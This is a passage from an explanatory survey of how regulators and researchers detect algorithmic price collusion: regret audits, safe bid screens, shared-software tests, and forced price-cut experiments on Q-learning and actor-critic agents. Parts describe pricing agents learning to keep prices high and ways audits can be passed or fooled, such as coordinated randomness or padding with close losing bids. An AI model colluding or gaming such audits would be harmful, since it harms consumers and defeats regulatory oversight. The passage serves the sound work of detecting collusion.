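This is positive whatever the cost, so an analyst who doesn't know the firm's costs can conclude that it was not maximising its current profit. A cartel might create such gaps by telling the designated losers to bid well above the designated winner, so that a small mistake cannot give the contract to the wrong firm. The cartel could defeat the test by adding a close losing bid to each auction.

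Chassang and Ortner warn that a firm can fail to maximise its current profit without colluding. It may have wrong beliefs about its rivals or make mistakes. It may also be thinking ahead. For example, it may bid low because each job makes the next one cheaper to do, or bid high because it already has a backlog.

Chassang and Ortner nevertheless favour tests of this kind, which they call safe. Firms that maximise their current profit pass a safe test with a probability that approaches 1 as the data accumulate, whatever the market is like. Unsafe screens can even help a cartel, because members can use the prospect of an official investigation to deter cheating. Chassang and Ortner cite work showing that safe tests do not create such opportunities for collusion, even if cartels adapt to the tests.

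### Calculating regret

The missing-bid test identifies firms that could have earned more by systematically changing their bids. Calibrated regret, also known as swap regret, measures how much more. It is the extra profit per round a seller would have earned by using the best single replacement for each price it charged, such as charging 0.52 every time it had charged 0.66, if rivals' prices and customers had stayed the same.

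In round t, let pₜ be the seller's price and xₜ(p) the quantity it would have sold at price p. With a unit cost of c, its profit at that price would have been uₜ(p) = (p − c) × xₜ(p). If σ(p) is the replacement for price p, calibrated regret over T rounds is

R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)].

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives an example that shows why the replacement should depend on the original price. One buyer arrives per round and values each of two sellers' goods at a random amount between 0 and 1. The buyer chooses the good whose value exceeds its price by more, or neither if both are priced above their value to the buyer. Seller 1 has a cost of 0.1 and can tell when a buyer values both goods at 0.5 or less. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. Seller 2 always charges 0.66. The table shows seller 1's average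 profit per round under its own prices and two alternatives.

| Seller 1's prices | Profit from low-value buyers | Profit from other buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.66, as charged | 0.020 | 0.158 | 0.178 |
| 0.52 for everyone | 0 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| 0.30 kept, 0.66 replaced by 0.52 | 0.020 | 0.177 | 0.197 |

No single price would have earned the seller more than it made, so a regulator who compared its profit only with that of the best single price would find nothing wrong. But replacing only the price of 0.66 would have raised its profit from 0.178 to 0.197 per round. Its calibrated regret is therefore about 0.019 per round, or 11% of its profit.

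### How regret relates to threats

Calibrated regret does not account for retaliation, because the calculation holds rivals' prices fixed. In the standard pricing game, two firms that charge the monopoly price each have a regret of 0.075 per period, the extra profit that either could earn by undercutting. An agent that holds the monopoly price because it is deterred by the threat of punishment therefore accumulates regret in every period, even though undercutting might reduce its long-run profit. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that a regret standard can identify sellers that have learned collusive strategies such as tit-for-tat, as well as sellers whose algorithms make statistical mistakes.

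But an auditor cannot tell these sellers apart by their regret. A firm that charges the monopoly price out of habit also has a regret of 0.075, even if its rival would never retaliate. Moderate regret can also arise when firms move at different speeds, as with the online retailers described earlier. In the standard game, the slow firm charges about 1.64, and its rival only makes the best reply. With the rival's price held fixed, the slow firm would have earned more at about 1.50, so its regret is 0.017, or 7% of its profit.

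A related measure, policy regret, compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by pricing differently, taking into account how rivals would have responded. An agent that keeps its price high because its rival plays grim trigger can have high calibrated regret and no policy regret. Comparing the two would show whether rivals' expected reactions justified the high price. But a log without deviations does not contain the rival reactions needed to calculate policy regret.

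### Auditing a seller from its own log

Hartline and colleagues propose requiring sellers who use pricing algorithms to demonstrate low calibrated regret. For each round, the seller logs the probability its algorithm assigned to each price, the price it drew, and the quantity it sold. The regulator needs neither the algorithm's code nor rivals' prices.

The log doesn't show how much the seller would have sold at other prices, so the regulator estimates this by giving more weight to sales at prices the algorithm seldom chose. Suppose the algorithm charges a certain price in 5% of rounds and sells 0.3 units on average when it does. The regulator divides the sales in each of those rounds by 0.05, which gives 6 units on average, and counts zero for every other round. The average over all rounds is then 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, which matches the average sales at that price.

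The regulator may not know the seller's cost either, only a plausible range. It therefore estimates regret at every cost in the range and uses the lowest result, which favours the seller. The seller passes if this estimate plus a margin of error is no more than 2r, where r is the regulator's target regret level. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α. A seller whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with at least that probability.

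For k possible prices, a highest price of P and a lowest choice probability of m, enough data means

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/m + 1)² rounds.

With ten prices up to 1, a target of 0.01, 95% confidence and each price chosen at least 1% of the time, the formula gives about 170 billion rounds. It covers the worst case, so less data may be enough in practice. Giving each of the ten prices a 1% minimum also means pricing at random in 10% of rounds, which could raise the seller's regret by as much as 0.1, ten times the target.

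The original audit works only if the algorithm gives every price some chance of being charged in every round. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) drop this requirement because a seller may have good reasons to avoid some prices. If the algorithm would never have charged a certain price in a given round, the regulator assumes the seller would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price it might have charged. If there is no such lower price, the regulator assumes every customer would have bought. The audit then uses the highest regret consistent with the log.

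This puts the burden of proof on the seller, the opposite of what a safe test does. In the market above, a competitive seller 1 would charge 0.50 and earn about 0.16 per round. If it never tried a lower price, the regulator would have to assume that it could have sold to everyone at 0.45 and earned 0.35, so the seller would fail despite having chosen the best price.

### An experiment with sellers that cannot retaliate

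Hartline and colleagues tested the refined method on Q-learning agents in a similar two-seller market, where the sellers' costs were 0.1 and 0.2 and there were 19 possible prices. They did 100 runs of a million rounds each. The competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55, but in most runs the agents settled on 0.60 and 0.65.

At seller 1's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012. This is above the 0.006 that Hartline and colleagues use as an example threshold, so the seller would be flagged. At an assumed cost of 0.3, the estimate fell to about 0.003, so the seller would not be flagged if the regulator considered costs up to 0.3 plausible. The estimate falls because a firm with higher costs would charge more even under competition. At a cost of 0.25, for example, a price of 0.60 is the best reply to a rival's price of 0.65. Hartline and colleagues therefore recommend investigating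 which costs are reasonable for the market.

These comparisons leave out the margin of error in the formal pass rule. The agents could choose each of their less favoured prices with a probability of only about 1 in 1,900, so the margin at 95% confidence is about 150, although no seller could earn even 1 per round. Every seller in the experiment, competitive or not, would therefore fail the formal rule. The experiment supports the estimate of regret, but it doesn't show that the full audit would work with a million rounds of data.

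The agents in this experiment kept one value for each price and no record of what their rival had charged, so they could not have retaliated against a particular price cut. Hartline and colleagues attribute the high prices to inaccurate estimates of what each price would earn. A regulator who treated a high regret score as evidence of punishment would be wrong about these agents.

### High prices without threats

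High prices can arise without punishment or bad learning. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market in which the cheaper of two sellers gets every sale, production costs nothing and customers will pay up to 1. Competition drives the price close to zero. The first seller uses a learning algorithm whose regret shrinks towards zero. The second draws its price each round from a fixed probability distribution and ignores everything the first seller does.

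Suppose the second seller is equally likely to charge any price between 0 and 1. If the first seller charges p, it wins with probability 1 − p and earns p × (1 − p) on average, so it learns to charge 0.5. Customers then pay 0.375 on average, far above the competitive level.

The second seller can do better by charging high prices more often. On a fine price grid, its best choice is to charge p or more with probability 0.37/p, for every p between 0.37 and 1. The first seller then earns about 0.37 per round at any price in that range. By adjusting these probabilities slightly, the second seller can make a price just below 1 the most profitable for the first. The second seller then undercuts the first in 63% of rounds and also earns about 0.37 per round on average. Customers pay about 0.74 on average, nearly three-quarters of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues confirmed numerically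 that the average price exceeds two-thirds of the monopoly price for the price grids they tried.

Neither seller punishes the other, and in the long run neither could gain much by switching algorithms. This contradicts economists' common view that high prices require either threats or a failure to optimise. However, the second seller's incentives do depend on how the first would react. If the second undercut the first's high price every round, it would earn nearly 1 per round until the first learned to charge less. That reaction would be an ordinary best reply, as with the fast online retailers.

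A regret audit would catch this arrangement if the regulator applied it to both sellers. The first seller would pass, but the second has regret of about 0.63 per round, because undercutting would have been much more profitable with the first seller's price held fixed. Hartline and colleagues (2025) reply that if both sellers' regret shrinks to zero, prices in markets like this one must become competitive.

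### What a pass or a fail can establish

If the log contains enough data, failing the audit shows that the seller passed up current profit under every level of seller cost the regulator considers plausible. The cause could be fear of retaliation, habit, poor learning, or a plan to earn more later. To find out whether fear of retaliation was responsible, an investigator would need to see how rivals respond to a price cut.

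If the cost range is narrow, a pass is good evidence that no threat was making the seller give up substantial immediate profit during the logged rounds. But it doesn't show that the seller wouldn't punish others. For example, two grim-trigger firms in a permanent price war both charge the Nash price and have no regret. If the log covers only the price war, both would pass, even though each is punishing the other.

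Random variation in bids can also hide coordination. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, honest bidders had some regret because they bid partly at random, and coordinating the random part did not increase that regret. An audit lenient enough to pass the honest bidders would therefore also pass the coordinated ones.

Chassang and Ortner suggest using regret to prevent collusion as well as detect it. They would require firms to run their pricing algorithm inside a second program, called a wrapper, which follows the algorithm's recommendations unless other prices would have earned more current profit. A firm could no longer keep its price high for fear of retaliation, because the wrapper does not count future losses. For the same reason, the wrapper could also stop a new firm from charging low prices to build up customers and experience. The guarantee holds only in the long run, and they leave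 open how quickly a wrapper would work in a realistic market.

### When competitors buy the same algorithm

Competitors may also coordinate by using the same outside company's pricing software, as plaintiffs have alleged in American lawsuits over apartment rents and hotel rooms. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) proposes a test for whether firms agreed to adopt the software or each decided independently. The test is whether the average price charged by adopters rises with the share of firms that have adopted.

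In his model, the software lets a firm adjust its price to changes in demand, which makes it worth buying even if no other firm has it. The developer can charge a firm at most the difference between its profit with the software and its profit without it. If firms decide independently, the developer gains nothing by designing the software to raise the average price. A firm without the software would benefit more from the higher prices than the adopters would, because it could undercut them, so firms would pay less for the software. If firms adopt together, no firm can stay out alone, and the developer does best by maximising their joint profit. The more firms take part, the fewer are left to undercut them, and the higher the price.

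Suppose average demand for a firm's product is 1 minus its own price plus half its rivals' average price, and production costs nothing. With independent adoption, the average price is 0.67 however many firms adopt. With coordinated adoption, when half the firms have adopted, adopters charge 0.78 on average and the remaining firms charge 0.68. When all have adopted, they charge 1.00 on average, which is the monopoly price.

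To apply the test, an analyst needs data on which firms adopted the software, what they charged, and costs and other influences on price. The adoption rate must also vary over time or between markets. If high-cost firms adopt first, adopters' average price may fall as lower-cost firms join, which would hide an agreement. The test also fails if every firm belongs to the cartel from the start, whether or not it uses the software, because prices are then already at the monopoly level.

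Assad and co-authors also ran this test in their study of German petrol stations. Harrington reports that stations using pricing software charged more on average where more stations had adopted it. That fits coordinated adoption, but it could also happen if firms bought the software independently and the programs then learned to keep prices high, as Assad and co-authors suggest.

A positive result would be evidence of an agreement to adopt, but not that anyone retaliates against firms that depart from it. Retaliation might not appear in the prices. Harrington points out that the developer could punish a firm that ignores the recommended price by cancelling its subscription.

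## Forcing one agent to cheat and watching the rival

A regret audit holds rivals' prices fixed, so it can't show how a rival would have responded to a price cut. Researchers who can run the agents can find out with a forced deviation test, which overrides one agent's price for one or more periods and records what the other agent does next. Calvano and colleagues made it the standard test for punishment in their 2020 study of Q-learning agents.

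### The original experiment

Calvano and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of agents in the standard pricing game. They treated a pair as settled once neither agent's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 periods. The settled pairs had an average profit index of 85%. About 64% of them charged constant prices, and the rest repeated short price cycles.

The test starts from these settled prices, with learning and exploration switched off. In period 1, Calvano and colleagues set one agent's price to the static best response, which earns the most in that period against the rival's usual price. The rival still charges its usual price because it has not yet seen the cut. From period 2 onwards, both agents follow their learned rules again. If a pair's prices cycled, they ran the test from every point in the cycle and counted the average as one observation. They then averaged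 the price paths over all 1,000 pairs.

On average, the rival cut its price sharply in period 2, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the agent forced to cheat earned less than it would have without cheating. Prices stayed well above the Nash level during the price war, and no pair used grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues explain that random exploration would sooner or later have set off a grim trigger and trapped both agents at low prices.

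Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues also tried every other possible price cut, and a 2019 draft of their study reports the results by starting price and size of cut. The table below shows three cuts for pairs that had settled on a price of 1.78. The last column, calculated from the demand formula, gives the price that would maximise the rival's current profit if the deviator kept its forced price.

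| Forced price | Rival's next price | Deviator's next price | Cuts that did not pay | Rival's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.74 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 98% | 1.59 |
| 1.62 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 97% | 1.54 |
| 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 99% | 1.45 |

The rival dropped its price to about 1.55 whether the forced cut was 4 cents or 35. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues' 2018 version of the study, *AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, used different demand parameters and described the punishment as proportional to the deviation. The later results don't support that description.

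When the deviator cut its price from 1.78 to 1.62, the rival lowered its own price by 23 cents. A firm that always played its best response, the price that maximises current profit, would have lowered its price by only about 7 cents, from 1.60 to 1.54. However, a rival that had charged 1.78 out of habit, and started maximising current profit only when something changed, would also have ended up near 1.54. The 4-cent cut better separates punishment from habit, because the rival went below its best response of 1.59. Calvano and colleagues also emphasise such small cuts. Both agents responded by going well below the forced price, which would be odd if they were drifting back to their usual prices.

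Their other evidence for punishment includes a correlation of 0.76 between the size of the rival's percentage cut and the profit index, across many combinations of learning settings. Part of this correlation may arise because rivals drop to similar prices wherever they start, which makes the cuts larger for pairs with higher prices. The rival's price fell from a usual 1.70 to about 1.53, and from 1.89 to about 1.57.

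With three or four firms, the price wars tended to be longer and harsher. When a firm entered and left the market at random, punishments were mild and a sizeable fraction of the forced price cuts were profitable.

### Calculating whether the cut pays

Let π* be the deviator's usual profit per period, π₁ its profit in the period of the cut, and π₂, π₃ and so on its profits afterwards. The cut changes its total discounted profit by

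(π₁ − π*) − [δ(π* − π₂) + δ²(π* − π₃) + …].

The first bracket is the immediate gain, and the second is the discounted cost of what follows. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on their 1,024 pairs with δ = 0.95. The average gain was 0.035 and the average discounted loss was 0.208, so the net result was

0.035 − 0.208 = −0.173.

Two firms that both charge 1.775, the average price in this replication, each earn about 0.322 per period. The deviator therefore gained roughly a tenth of a period's profit from the price cut, then lost nearly two-thirds of a period's profit. Earning 0.322 in every period has a discounted value of 0.322/(1 − 0.95) = 6.44, so the net loss was about 2.7% of that. Calvano and colleagues report a loss of 3% to 4%.

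In this game, even a short punishment can make a price cut unprofitable. A single period in which both firms charge 1.55 costs each firm about 0.068, twice the average gain from the cut. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, one round of punishment was never quite enough to make defection unprofitable.

The price cut was not profitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92%). In the other 78, the rival's response was too mild to cancel the gain. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, by 0.303 on average. A drop of that size would take its price from 1.775 to about the Nash price, and it is larger than the drop Calvano and colleagues found. In 98% of pairs, both agents returned to their usual prices or price cycle, after 4.7 periods on average.

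An unprofitable price cut does not prove that the rival punished it, because the deviator's profit also depends on its own later prices, as in Courthoud's experiment with agents that could not see each other's prices. An investigator therefore has to check both that the deviator lost profit and that the rival reacted. Researchers disagree about what it proves when both happen. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reject the punishment interpretation, and *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm.

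### Changing the discount factor

If the prospect of later losses keeps prices high, agents trained to put less weight on the future should charge less. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, the profit index fell from over 80% to 16%. That is close to competitive pricing, because rounding the Nash price up to the next available price would alone give an index of about 12%. Agents with no memory, which could not punish anyone, also earned only slightly more than rounding would explain.

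The small rise in profits below δ = 0.35 probably came from the learning process. In Q-learning, δ also affects how quickly new experience replaces old estimates. Calvano and colleagues put the relative weight of new information at roughly α(1 − δ), where α is the learning rate. With their α of 0.15, that weight is 0.0075 at δ = 0.95 and 0.0975 at δ = 0.35, 13 times as high. Agents that overwrite their estimates this quickly can fail to learn the best price.

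*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) reports how pricing varied with δ in a market where agents can see whether demand is high or low. With a high δ, the agents charged more in booms than in downturns. With a lower δ, they charged less in booms, because undercutting is most tempting when there are many customers to win. At still lower values, they priced competitively in both.

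An analyst can also change δ in the profit calculation without retraining the agents. Suppose the average loss in the replication were spread evenly over the three periods after the price cut. The cut would then be profitable only if δ were below about 0.32. This calculation shows how impatient a firm would have to be to profit from the cut, whereas retraining shows whether impatient agents would have learned to charge high prices.

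### Agents that take turns

Klein (2021) applied the test in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* to Q-learning agents that take turns setting prices. Each price lasts two periods, and an agent responds only to its rival's current price. Production costs nothing, and the cheaper seller gets every customer. If both sellers charge 0.50, each earns 0.125 per period, but one that cuts its price to 0.33 earns 0.222 until the other responds.

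Klein trained 1,000 pairs of agents with seven possible prices. In 667 pairs, profits were above the competitive benchmark and neither agent could have gained by changing its strategy. Klein forced one agent to cut its price in the 241 of these pairs that had reached the highest possible joint profit. The cut set off a downward spiral in prices, which returned to 0.50 after a few periods, and left the deviator worse off. That loss is unsurprising, because Klein had selected pairs in which neither agent could gain by deviating, but the test showed what the punishment looked like.

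The average price path was misleading, however. Each pair's price jumped straight back to 0.50 after the price war, but the average rose gradually because the jumps came at different times. If a third of the pairs jump back in each of three successive periods, the average rises in three steps even though no pair charges an intermediate price.

With 25 possible prices, most pairs settled into Edgeworth cycles like those in petrol prices. Hardly any of these pairs played best replies to each other. A forced cut is harder to interpret in such a market, because prices would have fallen and then jumped anyway. Raising δ increased average profits but made mutual best replies rarer, and when δ was very close to 1 the agents failed to learn properly.

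### A one-period punishment and a matched return

In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Kevin Frick tested agents that use soft actor-critic, which replaces the Q-learning table with neural networks. Each experience also changes the estimates for similar prices, so the agents need about 50,000 periods of training instead of roughly a million.

Frick trained 100 pairs of agents. He then froze the networks, removed the random variation from the agents' prices and let each pair settle for 50 periods. Next, he forced each agent in turn to cut its price to the static best response for one period. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of these tests (95% interval: 30% to 43%).

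When the price cut was unprofitable, the agents punished for one period and then gradually raised their prices together. They remember only the previous period's prices, so they cannot count how long a punishment has lasted. Each agent responds to a matching pair of low prices by charging slightly more. As long as both do so, their prices match again and prompt another increase, until they return to their level before the cut.

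Frick checked whether averaging had produced this pattern by plotting how far prices were from their starting level in each period, across all the runs that passed the profitability test. If pairs had jumped back at different times, as Klein's did, the middle periods would have shown a wide spread, with some pairs at their old prices and others still at the bottom. Frick reports that the fall and return appeared in every run he kept, with less variation than among Calvano and colleagues' agents, though the severity of the punishment still varied.

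This check provides little information about the runs Frick left out. In about a fifth of the simulations where the cut was profitable, the rival also punished it, but too weakly to deter it. Frick describes the gains from profitable cuts as typically hundredths of a percent. Gains this small don't show that punishment almost worked, because he spreads each gain over 100 periods and most of his agents charged too little for undercutting to be worth much. Their average profit index was about 30%, which corresponds to a price of about 1.56. At that price, the best one-period cut raises profit by about 1% for that period, or 0.01% over 100 periods, even if the rival never responds.

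When prices are low, an agent can also pass the test without any punishment, because there is little to gain from cutting a price that is already competitive. After only 10,000 periods of training, when prices were still close to the Nash level, 41% of the cuts were unprofitable.

### What the test can detect

The size of the forced cut affects both how tempting it is and how the rival reacts. If both firms charge 1.775, a cut to the static best response gains about 0.031, while a cut to the Nash price gains only 0.011 and is therefore easier to deter. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar, 2025) found no robust punishment after a forced cut to the Nash price in a market with rising costs, although the agents earned high profits.

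In one of Frick's runs, the agents returned to high prices after small price cuts, but after a large one they moved permanently to a price near the Nash level. A test that used only small cuts would have missed this lasting punishment, which resembles grim trigger.

A one-period price cut can also miss an agent that ignores a first cut and punishes a second. Calvano and colleagues tried five-period deviations and saw a similar pattern of punishment followed by a return to the earlier prices. When Frick repeated the forced price for five periods, 83% of the cuts that had been unprofitable at one period were still unprofitable. Neither check covers a deviator that plans its later prices to exploit the rival's response.

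The starting state matters because prices that are already moving can look like a reaction to the cheating. Letting prices settle for 50 periods first, as Frick does, reduces this problem, and starting from every point in a cycle keeps the result from depending on one arbitrary moment. The investigator should also force each agent to cheat in turn, since forcing only one tests only its rival's response. One agent may punish while the other is only deterred.

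When frozen agents choose prices without randomness, repeating the same cut from the same state always gives the same result, so more evidence has to come from other starting states or from more independently trained pairs. With 1,024 pairs, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso estimated the share of unprofitable cuts to within about 2 percentage points. They also trained five pairs with Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, and the cut was unprofitable in all five, but that result is compatible with a true share as low as 48%. Agents that choose partly at random, such as most language models, also need repeated runs with and without the cut.

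Averages across pairs are useful for describing a type of algorithm, but they can hide large differences between pairs. Siegieda (2026) criticises studies that report only mean prices and profits for the same reason. Calvano and colleagues found that learned strategies varied so much that their average was an almost flat response, which described none of the agents. A regulator investigating two particular firms needs a verdict on that pair. In the replication, price cuts lost money on average, but in about one pair in 13 the punishment was too weak to make the cut unprofitable.

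## Controls that tell retaliation from look-alike patterns

After a forced price cut, the rival usually cuts its own price and both prices then climb back. Calvano and colleagues read this pattern as punishment followed by renewed cooperation. Other researchers have since shown that the same pattern, or the high prices that precede it, can arise without a complete reward-punishment scheme. To choose between these explanations, an experimenter needs controls, extra tests whose results should depend on what produced the pattern.

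### A pattern that holds for only one firm

In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel construct a counterexample with only two prices, the monopoly price (C) and the Nash price (D). In the standard pricing game, each firm earns 0.3375 per period if both charge C and 0.2229 if both charge D. If only one charges D, it earns 0.3679 and the other earns 0.1180. The two firms follow different rules:

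| | Both charged C | Only the rival charged D | Only this firm charged D | Both charged D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | C | C | D | C |
| Firm 2 | C | D | C | C |

Suppose both firms have been charging C and an experimenter forces firm 1 to charge D. In the next period, firm 2 charges D because its rival did, and firm 1 charges D because its own last price was D. Both then return to C. Firm 1 gains 0.0304 in the first period and loses 0.1146 in the second, so the price cut is unprofitable if the discount factor δ is above 0.27. Two firms playing win-stay lose-shift would produce the same prices.

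However, firm 1 keeps charging C when firm 2 cheats, so firm 2 could earn 9% more by charging D in every period. Den Boer and his co-authors conclude that even in a single run, the drop and return do not show that each firm's rule is a best reply to the other's. Firm 2's rule does punish firm 1, though, so the example is mainly a warning against testing only one firm. Forcing firm 2 to cheat would immediately show that firm 1 doesn't respond.

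With two prices there are 256 possible pairs of rules, few enough to check them all. When agents are patient and explore little, three pairs are equilibria: both firms always defect, both play grim trigger, or both play win-stay lose-shift. Of 1,000 pairs of Q-learning agents, 41% reached win-stay lose-shift, 2.4% reached grim trigger and 3.6% always defected. The other 53% did not reach an equilibrium. Since both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time by the end, much of the high pricing came from pairs in which at least one firm could have earned more by changing its rule. With 15 prices, the number of possible pairs of rules has 530 digits, which is too many pairs to check.

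### Price rises that draw the same response

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price wars follow price rises as well as cuts, although a cartel has little reason to punish a member for charging too much. Some of their agents settled on outcomes worse for them than the Nash outcome and penalised departures from those outcomes.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same response to price rises in their 1,024 pairs. They forced one agent up to the monopoly price for a period, and in 960 pairs (94%) the rival lowered its price, on average from about 1.78 to about 1.51. Both prices then returned to their earlier level. The most profitable reply to the monopoly price is about 1.66, so the average cut went further than an ordinary best response would.

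Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, reply that genuine collusion can include punishing price rises, since grim trigger reacts to any departure from the agreed price. They still find it puzzling that agents would learn such a rule by trial and error. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment rule can react to price rises, and also base their argument on the other controls.

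A forced price rise is most informative if the rival does not retaliate. An agent that punishes cuts but tolerates rises is probably reacting to undercutting rather than to disturbances in general. If it reacts to both in the same way, it could be following a strict punishing rule or an arbitrary habit.

### High prices that come from learning alone

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes how two learning agents can keep returning to cooperation without any threat of punishment. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma with no memory of earlier rounds. Each estimates the value of cooperating and the value of defecting, and updates only the estimate for the action it just took.

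The earlier prisoner's dilemma illustrates the mechanism if we ignore future payoffs. While both agents cooperate, each estimates that cooperating pays about 3. Each occasionally tries defecting, which pays 5, so the estimates for defecting rise until one agent switches. The other now earns 0 by cooperating and soon switches too. Defecting then pays each agent only 1, so the estimates for defecting fall. The agents rarely try cooperating during this time, so their estimates for cooperating stay near where they were when the other side cooperated. Before long, cooperating looks better to both, and they return to it at about the same time.

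Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. In a log it would look like a price cut, a matching cut, a period of low prices and a joint recovery, although neither agent can remember a price cut. The cycle occurs only while the agents are learning, so freezing them before a forced cut rules it out as an explanation for the rival's response. It could still explain how prices became high during training. Coupling disappears if the algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed.

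Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, study even simpler agents, which track the average payoff of each price and don't know that a rival exists. Two identical agents that never choose at random always make the same choice. Each therefore sees only what happens when both prices are high or both are low, and concludes that the high price pays more. Douglas et al. prove that such pairs always end up charging the high price. Pairs that keep exploring at random never do so in the long run, and pairs whose random exploration fades sometimes do.

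High prices can also become permanent when agents remember the previous period's prices. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that Q-learning firms may not try undercutting while exploring, so they never learn that it is profitable and keep the high price once exploration ends. The proof derives a lower bound on the probability from a single sequence of prices, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. The same argument applies to the competitive price.

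Chica and his co-authors also show which learned values lead to naive collusion, in which firms keep prices high without punishing anyone, and which lead to grim trigger. Someone who can read these values in the agents' tables can therefore tell the two strategies apart.

### Removing memory and patience

In their 2023 article, Calvano and colleagues call collusion genuine if a reward-punishment scheme keeps prices high, and spurious if the agents have just failed to find a more profitable price. To separate the two, they trained agents in settings where punishment could not work because the agents either had no memory or placed almost no weight on the future. The two sellers offered identical products that cost 1 to make, and customers would pay up to 2.

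The result depended on how the agents explored. Some began with unrealistically high estimates for every price and tried each one until its estimate came down. These agents settled on high prices even when they had no memory, or had memory but δ was close to zero. Others explored at random, as in the 2020 study. Without memory, they almost always charged about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With a one-period memory, they charged competitive prices when δ was low and earned more than 80% of monopoly profits when δ was high enough. The patient agents that had explored at random punished forced price cuts, but the agents whose high prices were spurious did not.

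Together with the similar results from 2020, this is the strongest evidence that failed learning did not fully explain the high prices and that future losses helped sustain them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested only δ = 0.95, so their results do not explain why patience matters.

But retraining tests only the training method. A particular pair of agents trained with memory and a high δ could still have settled on high prices by habit. To find out whether it did, an experimenter has to examine the rules the pair learned.

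### How much a return to high prices proves

Once two Q-learning agents are frozen, the last pair of prices determines the next pair. There are only 225 possible pairs, so prices must eventually settle on one pair or repeat a cycle of pairs. That constant pair or cycle is called an attractor, and the starting pairs that lead to it are its basin.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed every starting pair of prices to its end point. In 914 of their 1,024 trained pairs of agents (89.3%), there was only one attractor, and all 225 starting pairs led to it. Prices in such a market go back to where they were after any forced change, which is why they returned after forced rises as well as forced cuts.

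As a control, researchers filled the agents' tables with random numbers and ran the same test. This is called a null model because it shows what result the test gives when the property of interest is absent.

| | Trained agents | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Prices returned after the forced cut | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average time to return | 5.1 periods | 14.1 periods |
| Average number of attractors | 1.13 | 3.39 |
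| Average share of starting pairs in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |

A return is only 1.4 times as likely with trained agents as with random tables (99.2% versus 70.4%), so a return alone is weak evidence of learned behaviour. But training makes the return faster and more reliable, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take as evidence of a joint habit.

However, a single attractor does not rule out punishment. If two firms play win-stay lose-shift in the two-price game above, every starting point leads back to joint cooperation, and undercutting is unprofitable for any δ above 0.27. A forgiving punishment scheme would therefore pass through low prices and always return to high ones, as most of the trained pairs do. But because of the null model, we cannot treat the return as proof of such a scheme.

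Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also examined what price each agent would set after every possible last price from its rival, holding the agent's own last price at its usual level. They compared these responses with the best-response curve, which rises steadily with the rival's price. The average rank correlation between the two was only 0.18, where 1 means that two quantities always rise together and 0 means that they are unrelated. For individual agents it ranged from −0.70 to 0.84.

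Some punishing rules would also score low on this measure. Suppose an agent charges 1.78, the tenth of the 15 prices, as long as its rival does too, and drops to one low price after any departure from 1.78. Its rank correlation with a steadily rising curve would be about 0.12. If it dropped its price only when the rival undercut it, the correlation would be about 0.85. The low average is therefore evidence against ordinary competition and rules that punish only undercutting, but not against rules that punish every departure.

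To check whether a table with 225 rows is too simple to contain a punishing rule, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such rules by hand. The first charged the Nash price for as long as the rival undercut, then stopped punishing. The second was a grim trigger that used its own last price to record that a punishment had started. When a scripted rival undercut for five periods, the first rule punished it for exactly five and the second punished it permanently. The table can therefore hold such rules, though this does not show that Q-learning can find them. The two-price simulations by den Boer and his co-authors suggest that it sometimes can, at least in a much simpler market.

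### Pairing agents with strangers

An agent that has learned a general strategy should be able to use it with a new partner. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learning agents with 20 possible prices, then switched off learning and swapped partners between training runs that differed only in their random numbers. Within the original pairs, the profit index was between 0.70 and 0.87, and after a forced price cut, prices fell and then recovered as usual. With new partners, the agents earned Nash profits on average.

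Pairs of agents that settled on the same price could respond very differently to a disturbance. One pair returned to the high price from every starting point, while another had several possible end points. When Eschenbaum and his co-authors combined one agent from each pair, prices could settle in several places, but never at the price both original pairs had charged. They describe this as overfitting, meaning each agent had adapted too closely to its original partner.

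Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 2,000 random pairings of agents from different runs. The price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which corresponds to a fall in price from about 1.78 to 1.53. It fell almost as far, to 0.138, when the two agents came from pairs that had settled on the same prices. If those prices were constant, two such agents starting at them would keep charging them, because both agents' tables prescribe it, but the agents lack a shared way to return to them from other prices.

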